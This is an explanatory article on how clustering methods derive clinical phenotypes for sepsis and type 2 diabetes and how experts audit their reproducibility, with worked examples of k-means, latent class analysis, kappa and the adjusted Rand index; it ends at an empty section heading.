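# Expert audit of machine-learned clinical phenotypes before they guide treatment

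## How computers sort patients into phenotypes

A clinical phenotype is a subgroup of patients who have the same condition and whose data show a similar pattern. For example, one patient with sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection) may have failing kidneys, while another has a high fever and breathlessness. Doctors have long noticed such differences, and researchers now also use computer programs to group patients with similar measurements. They have proposed machine-learned phenotypes for sepsis, asthma, diabetes and acute respiratory distress syndrome (a form of sudden lung failure), among other conditions.

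Phenotypes might help doctors choose treatments, because a drug that shows no benefit in a trial of unselected patients may help one subgroup and harm another. But a phenotype describes a group on average, and an individual patient may fit poorly in the group the program assigned. Experts audit phenotypes to try to catch such errors before they affect treatment, so they need to know how the program formed the groups.

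### Two things with one name

Researchers use "phenotype" in two senses and rarely specify which one they mean. One is the subgroup just described. The other comes from medical informatics, where phenotyping means finding patients with specific conditions or outcomes (Banda, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2018, *Advances in Electronic Phenotyping*). This second kind of phenotyping answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a record belongs to someone with sepsis. A rule or model that answers such a question is better called a "case definition", which leaves "phenotype" for the subgroup.

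The simplest case definitions are rules about diagnosis codes. *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) describes several for sepsis. An "explicit" strategy accepts only codes that name sepsis or septic shock. The Angus strategy accepts a code for infection together with a code for organ dysfunction in the same episode of care. Labels taken from billing codes tend to have high specificity and low sensitivity. They seldom mark a patient without sepsis as septic, but they miss many patients who have it, sometimes only because the physician wrote a related term that the coder could not code as sepsis.

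Every phenotype study starts from a case definition. The best-known sepsis phenotypes come from Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, a project known as SENECA. They began with 1,309,025 patient encounters at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals and kept the 20,189 in which, within six hours of arrival, the patient had signs of a suspected infection (a body fluid culture plus antibiotics) and at least two points on the SOFA score, a scale of organ failure that runs from 0 to 24. The program will give a phenotype even to patients who were wrongly included under the definition.

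### From records to clusters

People choose the variables before any program runs, and teams choose differently. Seymour and colleagues chose 29, including age, heart rate, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and lactate, and used the most abnormal value of each from the first six hours. *Machine learning identifies clinical sepsis phenotypes that translate to the plasma proteome* used only variables that were routine in intensive care, had less than 30% of their values missing, and reflected organ damage rather than a treatment. The last condition is sensible because without it the clusters may partly reflect what doctors did.

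Hospital data have many missing values, but k-means, the method most of these studies use, requires a value for every variable in every patient. *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes* (Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the SENECA data, 21 of the 29 variables had more than 20% of values missing, and 12 had more than half missing. Both teams used multiple imputation, which predicts each missing value several times from the patient's other values, producing copies of the data that differ where the prediction is uncertain. This works well when values are missing by accident, but often they are missing for a reason. *Phenotype clustering in health care* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of bilirubin, a liver test that was not ordered because nobody suspected a liver problem, and notes that there is no consensus on how to handle such gaps.

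The next step is to scale the variables. Clustering treats each patient as a point in space and two patients as similar when their points lie close together, so the units strongly affect which patients count as similar. For example, six invented patients have a mean creatinine of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and a mean platelet count of 200 with a standard deviation of 50 (platelets are the blood cells that help clotting). Subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the scaled columns.

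| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Platelets (×10⁹/L) | Scaled creatinine | Scaled platelets | Final cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 270 | −1.4 | +1.4 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 190 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| C | 1.8 | 250 | −0.2 | +1.0 | 1 |
| D | 2.2 | 150 | +0.2 | −1.0 | 2 |
| E | 3.0 | 210 | +1.0 | +0.2 | 2 |
| F | 3.4 | 130 | +1.4 | −1.4 | 2 |

On the raw numbers, a difference of 20 in platelets counts ten times as much as a difference of 2.0 in creatinine, although the first is trivial and the second separates normal kidneys from badly damaged ones. The best split of the raw data into two groups is A, C, E against B, D, F, which sorts by platelets and ignores the kidneys altogether. Scaling changes the answer to A, B, C against D, E, F. (For lopsided variables, where a few patients have enormous values, researchers usually take logarithms first.)

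K-means finds the groups by repetition. The analyst fixes the number of clusters, here two, and the program picks two patients at random, say B and C, as starting centres. Each remaining patient joins the nearer centre, so A and E go with C, while D and F go with B. The program then moves each centre to the average position of its members, called the centroid, and measures the distances again. B is now 1.37 from its own centroid and 1.33 from the other, so it switches groups. E is also closer to the other centroid and switches the opposite way. The program averages again, no patient changes group, and it stops. One final centroid has a creatinine of 1.1 and a platelet count of 237, and the other has 2.9 and 163. A different random start can produce different groups, so analysts run the procedure many times.

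An elbow plot helps the analyst choose the number of clusters by showing how tightly patients sit around their centroids as that number grows. For the six patients, the sum of squared distances to the centroids is 12.0 with one cluster, 4.3 with two, 2.9 with three and 1.6 with four. The sum keeps falling until it reaches zero, when each patient has their own cluster, so the analyst looks for the bend in the curve, which here is clearly at two. The silhouette score measures how well a patient fits their cluster. It is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, where *a* is the patient's average distance to fellow members and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means a close fit, 0 means the patient is on the border between clusters, and a negative score suggests the patient is in the wrong cluster. Patient A scores 0.54, B only 0.25, and the average over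 all six is 0.38.

Real data seldom point clearly to one number of clusters, so the number of phenotypes in a disease depends to a fair extent on the judgement of the people who ran the analysis. *Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions*, a study of critically ill patients in China, reported average silhouette scores between 0.12 and 0.26 for two to eight clusters. The researchers chose three clusters, which scored best, although all the scores were weak, and asked two clinical experts to confirm the choice. In *Coagulation phenotypes in sepsis and effects of recombinant human thrombomodulin*, one plot supported two, three or four clusters, another supported two or four, and a further statistic favoured four, which the study used.

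Consensus clustering guards against groups that appear only because of which patients happened to be sampled. The program clusters a random subset of the patients and repeats this many times. For each pair of patients, it records how often they were grouped together in the runs that included both. Yoon and colleagues made 11 imputed copies of each hospital's data and drew 20 samples of 80% from each copy, so each set of groups is based on 220 clusterings. Seymour and colleagues wanted values above 0.8 for pairs within a cluster. However, every run uses the same variables and scaling, so a bad choice of either affects all of them.

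The program returns only numbered groups, which people then name after looking at what the members have in common. Seymour and colleagues called theirs α, β, γ and δ: α patients had the fewest abnormal results, β patients were older with more chronic illness and kidney trouble, γ patients had more inflammation, and δ patients had more liver dysfunction and shock. In-hospital mortality was 2% in α and 32% in δ. It is easy to read too much into these descriptions, because the groups overlap. Median creatinine was highest in β, at 2.3, yet about a quarter of β patients were below 1.6 and about a quarter of δ patients were above 2.8.

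Once the centroids exist, the computer places a new patient by scaling the patient's values as before, measuring the distance to each centroid and choosing the nearest. Seymour and colleagues placed patients from three earlier drug and treatment trials this way. Suppose a seventh patient, G, arrives with a creatinine of 2.1 and platelets of 205. G is 1.16 from the centroid of cluster 1 and 1.13 from that of cluster 2, and so belongs to cluster 2. With platelets of 210, G would have gone to cluster 1. The output doesn't show that G was a borderline case unless someone asks for the distances, and the method must assign every patient to a cluster. Some other methods can leave patients unassigned. For example, density-based clustering, which looks for crowded regions of the data, leaves outliers without a group.

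### Probabilities in place of hard assignments

Latent class analysis instead assumes that each patient belongs to a hidden class, and that symptoms and test results occur at different frequencies in each class. The program finds the class sizes and frequencies that best fit the data, then uses them to calculate the probability that a given patient belongs to each class.

The backward step uses Bayes' rule, as an invented example shows. Class 1 holds 60% of patients and class 2 holds 40%. High lactate occurs in 10% of class 1 and 50% of class 2, and low platelets occur in 20% of class 1 and 40% of class 2. For a patient with both, multiplying each class's share of patients by its two rates gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012 for class 1 and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.080 for class 2. The probability of class 2 is therefore 0.080 out of 0.092, or 87%. For a patient with low platelets but normal lactate,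 it is 43%. Nearest-centroid sorting would give both patients a label without showing that one assignment is more certain than the other.

The multiplication is valid only if the variables are independent of one another within each class. Including two tests that measure nearly the same thing would count the same evidence twice. *Latent class analysis of imaging and clinical respiratory parameters*, a study of lung failure in COVID-19, therefore dropped variables with a correlation above 0.7. To choose the number of classes, analysts commonly use the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra classes, along with entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when most patients clearly belong to one class. Seymour and colleagues ran a latent class analysis to check their k-means result and again chose four groups. They also counted the patients whose probability of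 class membership was between 45% and 55%.

Mayer, Lactaoen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning*, applied a version of the method to 44,642 adults with asthma. They wanted to identify "T2-high" asthma, a form with a particular kind of inflammation that responds better to inhaled steroids. It has no agreed definition, so they wrote clinical knowledge into the model as starting assumptions, for example that about 80% of patients with a raised count of eosinophils (a white blood cell) belong to the class. The model could still learn from the data, including from which values were missing. A test for allergic antibodies was missing for 78.3% of patients in the T2-high class and 99.6% of the others. Most patients' probabilities of being T2-high were near 0.03 or 0.98, but many were closer to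 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 labels 36.3% of the cohort T2-high and treats a patient at 0.51 like one at 0.98. Mayer and colleagues recommend the method for exploration and generating hypotheses rather than for predicting an individual's risk.

### Learning from a few labels

Experts can sometimes give the right answer, but not for every record. A gold-standard label comes from a clinician who has read the whole chart, which makes it expensive. Al-Sultani and colleagues describe a committee of 18 specialists who labelled 375 emergency visits for sepsis, with two experts on each case. A silver-standard label, such as a diagnosis code, is a cheap substitute that exists for every patient but is sometimes wrong.

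Semi-supervised methods combine a few gold labels with a large number of records that have silver labels or none. Weakly supervised methods use only silver labels; *Learning statistical models of phenotypes using noisy labeled training data* (Agarwal, Podchiyska and colleagues, 2016) was an early example. The algorithm in *Label efficient phenotyping for Long COVID using electronic health records* uses both kinds of label. Researchers first trained models on records from the US veterans' health system to predict whether a patient had the Long COVID code, U09.9, which is an imperfect sign of the illness. They trained separate models for different groups, such as patients infected before and after the code came into use, and then merged the results into one probability per patient. They used chart-review labels only in the last step, to train a final model that corrected these rough estimates.

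These methods mostly produce case definitions, and even for that purpose they remain a minority approach. *Trends and opportunities in computable clinical phenotyping*, a scoping review, found that semi-supervised learning was the core method in 7.2% of its studies. For a newly proposed subgroup, more money would not solve the labeling problem, because clinicians cannot label records for a phenotype that medicine has not yet defined.

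### Why clusters come without an accuracy figure

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A case definition has an accuracy because a chart reviewer can say whether each patient had Long COVID. Clusters from unlabelled data have no accuracy, because nothing outside the calculation determines whether patient G belongs to cluster 2.

Finding clusters does not show that a disease has distinct kinds, because every clustering method returns groups even when the data contain none, as Loftus and colleagues stress. They compare some data to apples and oranges, which form natural groups, and other data to a pizza, which can be sliced anywhere. They describe a plot called OPTICS that helps to distinguish the two. A jagged curve suggests natural groups, while a smooth one suggests a single mass, which suits a slicing method such as k-means or perhaps no clustering at all. Seymour and colleagues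 chose k-means on the basis of OPTICS plots. If they read the plots as Loftus and colleagues do, the four sepsis phenotypes may be slices of a single mass rather than natural groups.

Silhouette scores and consensus values measure how neatly patients divide into groups, but an arbitrary division can also be neat. Differences in mortality show that a grouping carries information about prognosis. But when Seymour and colleagues divided trial patients into quarters by an ordinary severity score, short-term mortality varied about as widely as it did across the phenotypes. A doctor choosing a drug would need evidence of a treatment interaction, meaning that the drug's effect differs between groups, and a difference in prognosis doesn't show that.

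So the phenotypes have to be checked against something external: another hospital's data, another method, biological markers that weren't used in the clustering, or clinicians' reading of the charts. Even then, the comparison can be inconclusive. Mayer and colleagues compared their asthma model with a simple rule based on allergy codes, skin tests and eosinophils. The model agreed with the rule on 47.9% of the patients the rule classified as T2-high. They suggest that the model had identified *uncontrolled* T2-high asthma, which is plausible, but without a reference standard nobody can tell whether the model or the rule misclassified the rest.

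All such checks compare two classifications of the same patients, and raw agreement flatters them. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 records and judge whether each assignment is correct. They agree on 170, or 85 in every 100, and each calls 160, or 80 in every 100, correct. Two people who said "correct" 80% of the time without looking would both say it for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of records and both say "wrong" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the reviewers actually covered:

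$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.53$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer had called half the records correct, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of records each reviewer called correct. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters.

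Kappa is meaningful only if each label means the same thing in both groupings, but cluster numbers are arbitrary. Yoon and colleagues therefore had to renumber each hospital's clusters to match the nearest SENECA phenotype before computing it. They also reported the adjusted Rand index, which avoids this problem by measuring how often pairs of patients are together in both groupings or apart in both. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance level.

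Kappa and the adjusted Rand index can give very different results, as the six patients show. The unscaled grouping puts A, C, E against B, D, F, and the scaled one puts A, B, C against D, E, F. With the labels matched as well as possible, four of the six patients agree and kappa is 0.33. This is the lowest kappa possible here, because two splits into threes can always be matched so that at least four patients agree. The index compares pairs of patients instead. Of the 15 possible pairs, each grouping puts six together, but only A–C and D–F are together in both. Chance would give 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4 such pairs, so the index is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) = −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

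### What an audit can examine

An audit can examine the phenotype, an individual patient's assignment, or the software tool, and any one of these can fail while the others are sound. To audit the phenotype, the auditor checks whether the same groups appear in other patients and under other reasonable choices of variables and scaling, and whether the groups differ in anything a doctor could act on. To audit an assignment, the auditor reads the record of a patient like G and judges whether the label fits. The tool pulls values from the hospital's system, fills the gaps, finds the nearest centroid and shows the result to a clinician. An error in units can make it fail. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, so patient B's healthy value of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre would be recorded as 88. If the software treats that 88 as milligrams per decilitre, it places B 86 standard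 deviations above the average and always assigns B to cluster 2.

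## Whether the same phenotypes appear in new patients

A doctor in Oslo can use a phenotype from Pennsylvania only if patients in Oslo fall into the same groups. Otherwise, a patient's label and any treatment chosen by it depend on whose data the program was trained on. Reproducibility is therefore the first test for a phenotype, but it can't be the only one, because groups can recur across countries without being distinct kinds of disease. Something similar may have happened in type 2 diabetes.

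Researchers test reproducibility in two ways. The much easier test to pass is to assign each new patient to the nearest of the original centroids. Every patient gets a label, so all the old groups will usually appear, even if clustering the new patients alone would not have produced them. The harder test is to cluster the new patients from scratch and then check, patient by patient, whether the new groups match the old ones.

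### Four sepsis phenotypes from Pennsylvania

Seymour and colleagues chose four phenotypes because adding a fifth or sixth improved the statistics very little. Of their 20,189 patients, 33% were α, 27% β, 27% γ and 13% δ. The groups changed little when the team left out the variables with the most missing values, when they also left out highly correlated variables, and when they used the first 12 hours of data instead of the first six.

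They then ran the harder test of clustering new patients from scratch, although these 43,086 patients were treated at the same 12 hospitals over the next two years. Four groups again fitted best, with similar sizes and characteristics, but their mortality was less consistent. In the first cohort, 28-day mortality was 5% in α, 13% in β, 24% in γ and 40% in δ. In the second it was 9%, 11%, 9% and 29%. Patients in γ were almost five times as likely to die as those in α in the first cohort, but no more likely in the second. The mix of patients may have changed, since 1.5% of hospital encounters met the same sepsis criteria in the first period and 3.8% in the second.

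Outside those hospitals, Seymour and colleagues used the easy test, assigning 583 patients with sepsis from pneumonia and 4,737 patients from three treatment trials to the nearest Pennsylvania centroid. All four phenotypes were present in the pneumonia cohort, with largely the same characteristics. This is reassuring, since patients resembling each centroid evidently exist elsewhere, but it is little evidence that those patients form four groups.

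Other researchers nonetheless treated the question as settled. *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis*, a 2023 trial protocol, calls the phenotypes "previously validated" in six studies with more than 60,000 patients. Those figures match the six datasets in Seymour and colleagues' own paper, including the one they derived the phenotypes from. The trial is designed to test whether a bundle of early treatments works better in some phenotypes than in others. It uses measurements from the first 24 hours of sepsis, whereas Seymour and colleagues used the first six hours in hospital.

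### The same method in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo

In June 2026 Yoon and colleagues published a test of the SENECA phenotypes in 48,246 patient encounters from three other health systems. They used the same sepsis criteria and, as far as they could, the same variables and clustering procedure. They clustered each city's patients separately into four groups, then also assigned each patient to the nearest SENECA centroid, so they could compare the two labels.

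| Site | Encounters | Variables available | Kappa against SENECA | Adjusted Rand index against SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 30,865 | 29 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Oxford | 15,575 | 29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Oslo | 1,806 | 26 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

These values are well above chance but far from perfect agreement. Yoon and colleagues also applied all four models' centroids (Stockholm's, Oxford's, Oslo's and SENECA's) to the Stockholm patients, using the 26 variables that every site had. All four models gave the same phenotype to 41% of patients, which is clearly more than chance, since four models that sorted patients at random into equal groups would agree on fewer than 2%. The other 59% of patients would change phenotype under at least one of the models.

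The phenotypes at the European sites shared some features that differed from SENECA's. In Pennsylvania, the γ phenotype had strong inflammation and the β phenotype had kidney dysfunction, but in all three European cities the two occurred together in phenotype 2. Stockholm and Oxford each had a phenotype of younger patients with low blood counts, which SENECA lacked. On Stockholm patients, the adjusted Rand index between the Stockholm and Oxford models was 0.57, while between the Stockholm and Oslo models it was only 0.32. Two of the four models therefore resemble each other fairly well, but that is a weaker result than finding the same four phenotypes at every site.

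Mortality still differed between phenotypes. Within 28 days it ranged from 5% to 33% across the four groups in Stockholm, from 7% to 21% in Oxford and from 10% to 44% in Oslo. These differences do not by themselves show that the phenotypes are real. Yoon and colleagues do not make clear whether these are the SENECA phenotypes or each site's own, but the argument is the same either way.

Phenotypes would differ in mortality even if sepsis had no types. If the risk of death rose in a straight line from 2% in the healthiest patient to 38% in the sickest, dividing that line into four equal parts would give mortalities of 6.5%, 15.5%, 24.5% and 33.5%. Dividing it into three would give 8%, 20% and 32%. With thousands of patients, both sets of differences would be highly significant, and neither division would be more correct than the other. The variables in these studies include lactate, blood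 pressure and kidney function, which all track how sick a patient is, so almost any division based on them will separate high risk from low. Yoon and colleagues make the same point when they call the mortality differences expected.

### Why the sepsis phenotypes did not carry over

Yoon and colleagues offer several candidate causes, and their data can't decide among them.

One possible explanation is missing data. SENECA had more gaps than any of the European cohorts, and its phenotypes seem to come from just one of its 11 imputed copies of the data. Yoon and colleagues suggest leaving out the variables with the most gaps. This may help, but other evidence suggests that missing data is not the whole explanation. Seymour and colleagues saw no substantial change when they left those variables out, and Oslo, which had the most complete data of the European cohorts, agreed with SENECA no better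 than Oxford did.

New patients may also be at a different stage of the illness. A patient who comes to hospital on the first day of an infection may have different test results from one who waits until the third, and how long people usually wait differs between countries. Boussina, Wardi and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation*, derived four sepsis phenotypes of their own from 11,519 emergency patients in San Diego and recorded each patient's phenotype three and six hours after arrival. Between those two times, 44.9% of patients changed phenotype. Moves between groups with similar outcomes were common, and the move from the lowest-mortality group to the highest was the rarest.

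Some of this movement may reflect when laboratory results arrived rather than changes in the illness. Boussina and colleagues carried each test value forward until a new one arrived and filled other gaps with the population average, so a first lactate result at hour four could move a patient whose condition was steady into a different group. Whatever the cause, the label at hour three is a poor guide to the label at hour six. This is compatible with SENECA, whose groups barely changed when the data window doubled, because a group's average features can stay the same while many of its members move to other groups.

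The clusters themselves may also be unstable, or four may be the wrong number. Yoon and colleagues tried only four clusters because they wanted to repeat SENECA. Other sepsis studies have settled on different numbers. *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients* divided 348 patients in Anhui, China, into three groups, although one of its plots supported two, three or four. Hilders, Lijović and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping*, found six groups among intensive care patients.

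Hilders and colleagues think the problem starts with ordinary clustering, which follows whatever pattern dominates the data. In sepsis this may be age, body weight or temperature rather than anything specific to the disease. They first trained a neural network to summarise each patient's course in a short list of numbers and to predict from it death within 90 days, remaining length of stay, and the need for a ventilator or dialysis. They then ran k-means on the summaries. They report that the summaries generalised well from 1,535 admissions in Amsterdam to 28,049 in an American database. The method steers the clusters towards things that matter to patients, but it also means that differences in mortality between the six groups are no evidence for them, because the network was trained to predict death.

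Finally, the validation study has weaknesses that could have lowered the agreement. Oslo lacked three of the 29 variables and included only patients received by a medical or sepsis response team. All three sites also replaced two variables with the closest available measure. Using urea in place of blood urea nitrogen is harmless, because they are the same substance expressed in different units and scaling removes the difference. The other replacement is not harmless, because the two variables measure different things even after scaling. SENECA counted immature neutrophils, or "bands", a sign that the bone marrow is releasing new white cells quickly, and their median share was 7%. The European sites used all neutrophils, with medians between 81% and 86%.

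This substitution can't explain all of the differences, because the Stockholm and Oslo models both used it and still differed from each other about as much as the Stockholm model differed from SENECA.

Scaling could have contributed too. Each site scaled its measurements using its own means and standard deviations before comparing patients with the shared centroids. The mean temperature was 38.2 °C in Stockholm and 37.1 °C in Oxford, with a standard deviation of 1.1 °C in both. A patient at 38.2 °C therefore counts as average in Stockholm but one standard deviation above average in Oxford, which moves the patient closer to a phenotype with high temperature. Using SENECA's means and standard deviations at every site would avoid this, but any difference in thermometers or laboratory methods would then directly affect the labels.

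These weaknesses do not justify using the SENECA phenotypes at the bedside, because a hospital adopting them would face the same substituted tests, gaps in the data and uncertainty about scaling.

### Diabetes groups that do recur

Type 2 diabetes has a better record. Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, clustered newly diagnosed patients in Scania, in southern Sweden. They used age at diagnosis, body mass index, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), antibodies against the insulin-producing cells, and two calculated estimates, one of how well those cells work and one of how strongly the body resists insulin. Five groups came out:

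- severe autoimmune diabetes, which the antibodies define and which covers type 1 diabetes and its slower adult form
- severe insulin-deficient diabetes, with high HbA1c
- severe insulin-resistant diabetes
- mild obesity-related diabetes
- mild age-related diabetes, with no extreme feature except age

The dispute concerns the last four, since an antibody test already identifies the autoimmune group.

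Slieker, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *Replication and cross-validation of type 2 diabetes subtypes based on clinical variables*, separately clustered cohorts from the Netherlands, Scotland and Scania, with 15,940 patients in total, for the European RHAPSODY project. The Scottish data had no fasting glucose, which the two calculated estimates require, so the team used C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production, instead. They also added HDL cholesterol. They found five groups in each cohort, all within type 2 diabetes. In Scania, they could compare these with Ahlqvist's original groups. The insulin-deficient, insulin-resistant and obesity-related groups matched with sensitivities above 80%, but adding HDL cholesterol split the age-related group in two, one with high HDL and one without.

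The Scanian comparison tests only the effect of changing the variables, because its patients come from the cohort in which Ahlqvist and colleagues found the groups. Slieker and colleagues tested the groups in new patients by assigning the members of each cohort to the centroids of the other cohorts and counting how many stayed in their group.

| Group | Share who kept their group, lowest to highest across comparisons |
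|---|---|
| Severe insulin-deficient | 85.6% to 97.1% |
| Mild with high HDL cholesterol | 73.3% to 92.9% |
| Mild obesity-related | 55.0% to 93.2% |
| Mild without extreme features | 40.8% to 78.1% |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 36.1% to 92.3% |

This result is far better than the one in sepsis, at least for the first two rows. Patients who changed groups mostly moved between the insulin-resistant group and the mild group without extreme features. Slieker and colleagues explain that these two groups differ in little except C-peptide, which the cohorts measured differently. The Scottish clinics did not ask patients to fast first, and food raises C-peptide. The median there was 1.9, against 1.0 in the Netherlands and 1.3 in Scania.

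Khamis, Abdul and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes*. They trained models on groups from 348 Emirati patients with long-standing diabetes, then used the models to predict the groups of 586 more recently diagnosed patients of several ethnicities in Dubai. They also clustered the 586 patients from scratch and compared the two sets of labels. They report adjusted Rand indices above 0.90 for the two severe groups. Agreement was much lower for the mild groups, and for one of them, an early-onset group, it was no better than chance in some versions of the analysis.

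The full cross-table published by Khamis and colleagues shows how many patients the models put in the same group as direct clustering did. When all five variables were used, direct clustering put 109 patients in the two severe groups, and the models agreed on 100 of them. It put the other 477 in the three mild groups, and the models agreed on 235, about half. Over all 586 patients, the adjusted Rand index works out at 0.31, not much above the sepsis figures. The severe groups replicate well in this study, but they contain fewer than one in five patients.

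Severity alone therefore does not explain which groups replicate. The insulin-deficient group replicated in both studies. The insulin-resistant group replicated in Dubai, where the researchers had measured fasting insulin, but replicated poorly in some of the RHAPSODY comparisons, where a mild group replicated well. It seems safer to conclude that a group replicates when one measurement clearly separates its members from other patients and all sites take that measurement the same way.

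### Recurring groups without natural boundaries

Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features*, asked whether type 2 diabetes has a natural number of groups. They ran k-means on data from 114,231 newly diagnosed patients in the Swedish national register, using nine routine variables that included age, HbA1c, blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney function. The elbow plot for one to ten clusters was a smooth curve with no bend. The average silhouette score was highest for two clusters but never rose above 0.15.

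A smooth elbow plot is hard to judge by eye, so the researchers compared it with one from artificial patients. They generated a dataset of the same size from a single bell-shaped distribution, matching the real data's averages and correlations (how strongly each pair of variables moves together). The artificial patients formed one group by construction, yet their elbow plot looked very similar to the real one.

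Lugner and colleagues made four clusters anyway, and could match each of them to one of Ahlqvist's groups. They argue that this match is to be expected. Suppose patients form a single long cloud in which weight and blood pressure rise together. K-means, set to find two clusters, will cut the cloud across the middle. If weight and blood pressure also rise together in another country, the cloud there will have the same shape and k-means will cut it in the same place. The two sets of centroids would agree almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index close to 1, even though there is only one kind of patient.

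The agreement between cohorts in RHAPSODY rules out that the groups are noise or a product of how one site takes its measurements. It does not show whether they are distinct types of patient or divisions of a continuous range.

The RHAPSODY team did look for a natural number of clusters, and reported five. Both teams used the gap statistic, which measures how much more tightly the real data cluster than points scattered evenly at random. Slieker and colleagues chose the number at which the curve levelled off. Lugner and colleagues looked for the number with the largest gap, and found a slight hint that it was one. The two studies disagree partly because they used different rules to choose a number from the same statistic. Evenly scattered points are also a fairly weak comparison, because they have none of the correlations between variables that real patients have. The single-cloud simulation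 keeps those correlations, so it is a stricter test.

The Swedish study is also limited, because the register contains no measure of insulin production or resistance, the features that define Ahlqvist's two severe groups. The match to the insulin-resistant group, for instance, is based on fairly high age and low HbA1c. The study also included only patients on diet or tablets, which probably excluded some of the most insulin-deficient people. Lugner and colleagues accept that true clusters may exist. Their result is strong evidence that routine measurements don't reveal such clusters, but weaker evidence that none exist.

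### Types or axes

If the groups are slices of a continuum, it may be better to place patients on axes instead of dividing them into groups. An axis is a scale on which every patient has a position, usually a weighted sum of the patient's measurements. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose this approach for sepsis in *Exploring disease axes as an alternative to distinct clusters for characterizing sepsis heterogeneity*. Yoon and colleagues cite their work, along with the San Diego study, as evidence that sepsis phenotypes from emergency departments fail to reproduce even within a single site.

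For the six invented patients in the creatinine and platelet table, subtracting scaled platelets from scaled creatinine gives scores from −2.8 for patient A to +2.8 for patient F. Patient G, who arrived later with a platelet count of 205, scores 0.0. A count of 210 would lower G's score by only 0.1, but that same change moved G from one cluster to the other.

The case for axes is that they keep this information. Lugner and colleagues argue that in diabetes, the values that assign a patient to a broad cluster could instead predict that patient's outcome directly, and in their data these values predicted outcomes better than the clusters did. Axes also handle change in a patient better. Lugner and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of patients with diabetes had moved to another cluster after five years, and many of those moves might be small changes on an axis.

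Defenders of distinct types can point to acute respiratory distress syndrome. Loftus and colleagues describe analyses of several trials that consistently found two phenotypes: one with high levels of inflammatory proteins and more shock, and another with less inflammation and a better prognosis. The insulin-deficient diabetes group is another plausible example. Doctors also have to make discrete decisions, such as whether to give a drug, so someone will have to set a cutoff.

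That last argument is weaker than it looks. Doctors treat blood pressure above a threshold although nobody thinks the threshold marks a natural gap between two kinds of people. They justify it by how well treatment works above and below it. Dividing a continuous disease into phenotypes could be justified in the same way, but the evidence would have to come from treatment effects, and little of it would come from the clustering.

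The number of patients who fall between groups would settle the dispute in a given disease. If there are types, few patients should be near the border of two groups, and better measurements should leave even fewer there, whereas an axis would put many patients in the middle however good the measurements are. In the Dubai study, about 43% of patients had features of more than one group, which fits an axis better, at least for the mild forms.

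Axes need testing in new patients too. *Construction of a sepsis recovery-failure axis and single-cell anchoring* built a scale from gene activity in blood and applied it to a separate cohort. The scale distinguished 28 patients with septic shock from 25 healthy people, which is not difficult. Scores did not differ statistically significantly between more and less severely ill patients at any time point.

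### Which checks to run

Resampling, the basis of consensus clustering, is the easiest check. Each run should use a different subset of the patients, a different imputed copy of the data and a different random start, because all three affect the result. A phenotype that fails this check needs no further testing, but one that passes may still not appear in new patients. SENECA's phenotypes met their consensus threshold and still didn't reappear in Europe.

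The analyst should also run the whole procedure, including the choice of the number of clusters, on simulated patients who have no groups, as Lugner and colleagues did, and ideally repeat this a few hundred times. If the silhouette and consensus scores of the real data fall within the simulated range, the groups are probably slices of a continuum. The simulations also show how often data without groups would reach a threshold such as SENECA's consensus value of 0.8. Real measurements can be skewed, however, and skewed data may differ from bell-shaped simulated data without containing any clusters. Taking logarithms first helps, and so does simulating data that match the shape of each variable's distribution.

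To test whether centroids transfer, a second hospital first clusters its own patients without seeing the first hospital's labels. It then assigns the same patients to the first hospital's centroids and compares the two sets of labels, as Yoon and colleagues and the RHAPSODY team did. The hospitals should agree beforehand on whose averages to use for scaling and how to handle tests that one of them lacks. They should report agreement separately for each phenotype, because high overall agreement can hide a phenotype that loses most of its members. If the illness changes quickly, it makes sense to repeat the assignment in the same patients a few hours later.

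A second clustering method shows whether the groups depend on the assumptions of the first. K-means favours compact, rounded groups. Latent class analysis makes different assumptions, and the spectral clustering that Boussina and colleagues used links each patient to similar patients and can find groups of irregular shape. The comparison has to be between the group labels each method gives to individual patients, because descriptions of the groups are too easy to match. For example, *Unsupervised phenotyping of sepsis using nonnegative matrix factorization of temporal trends* likens one of its subgroups to SENECA's α because both were young with low mortality, and another to δ because both had high mortality. Any two methods that sort patients roughly by how sick they are would produce matches like these, even if they grouped a large share of the patients differently.

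## Patients whom a phenotype describes badly

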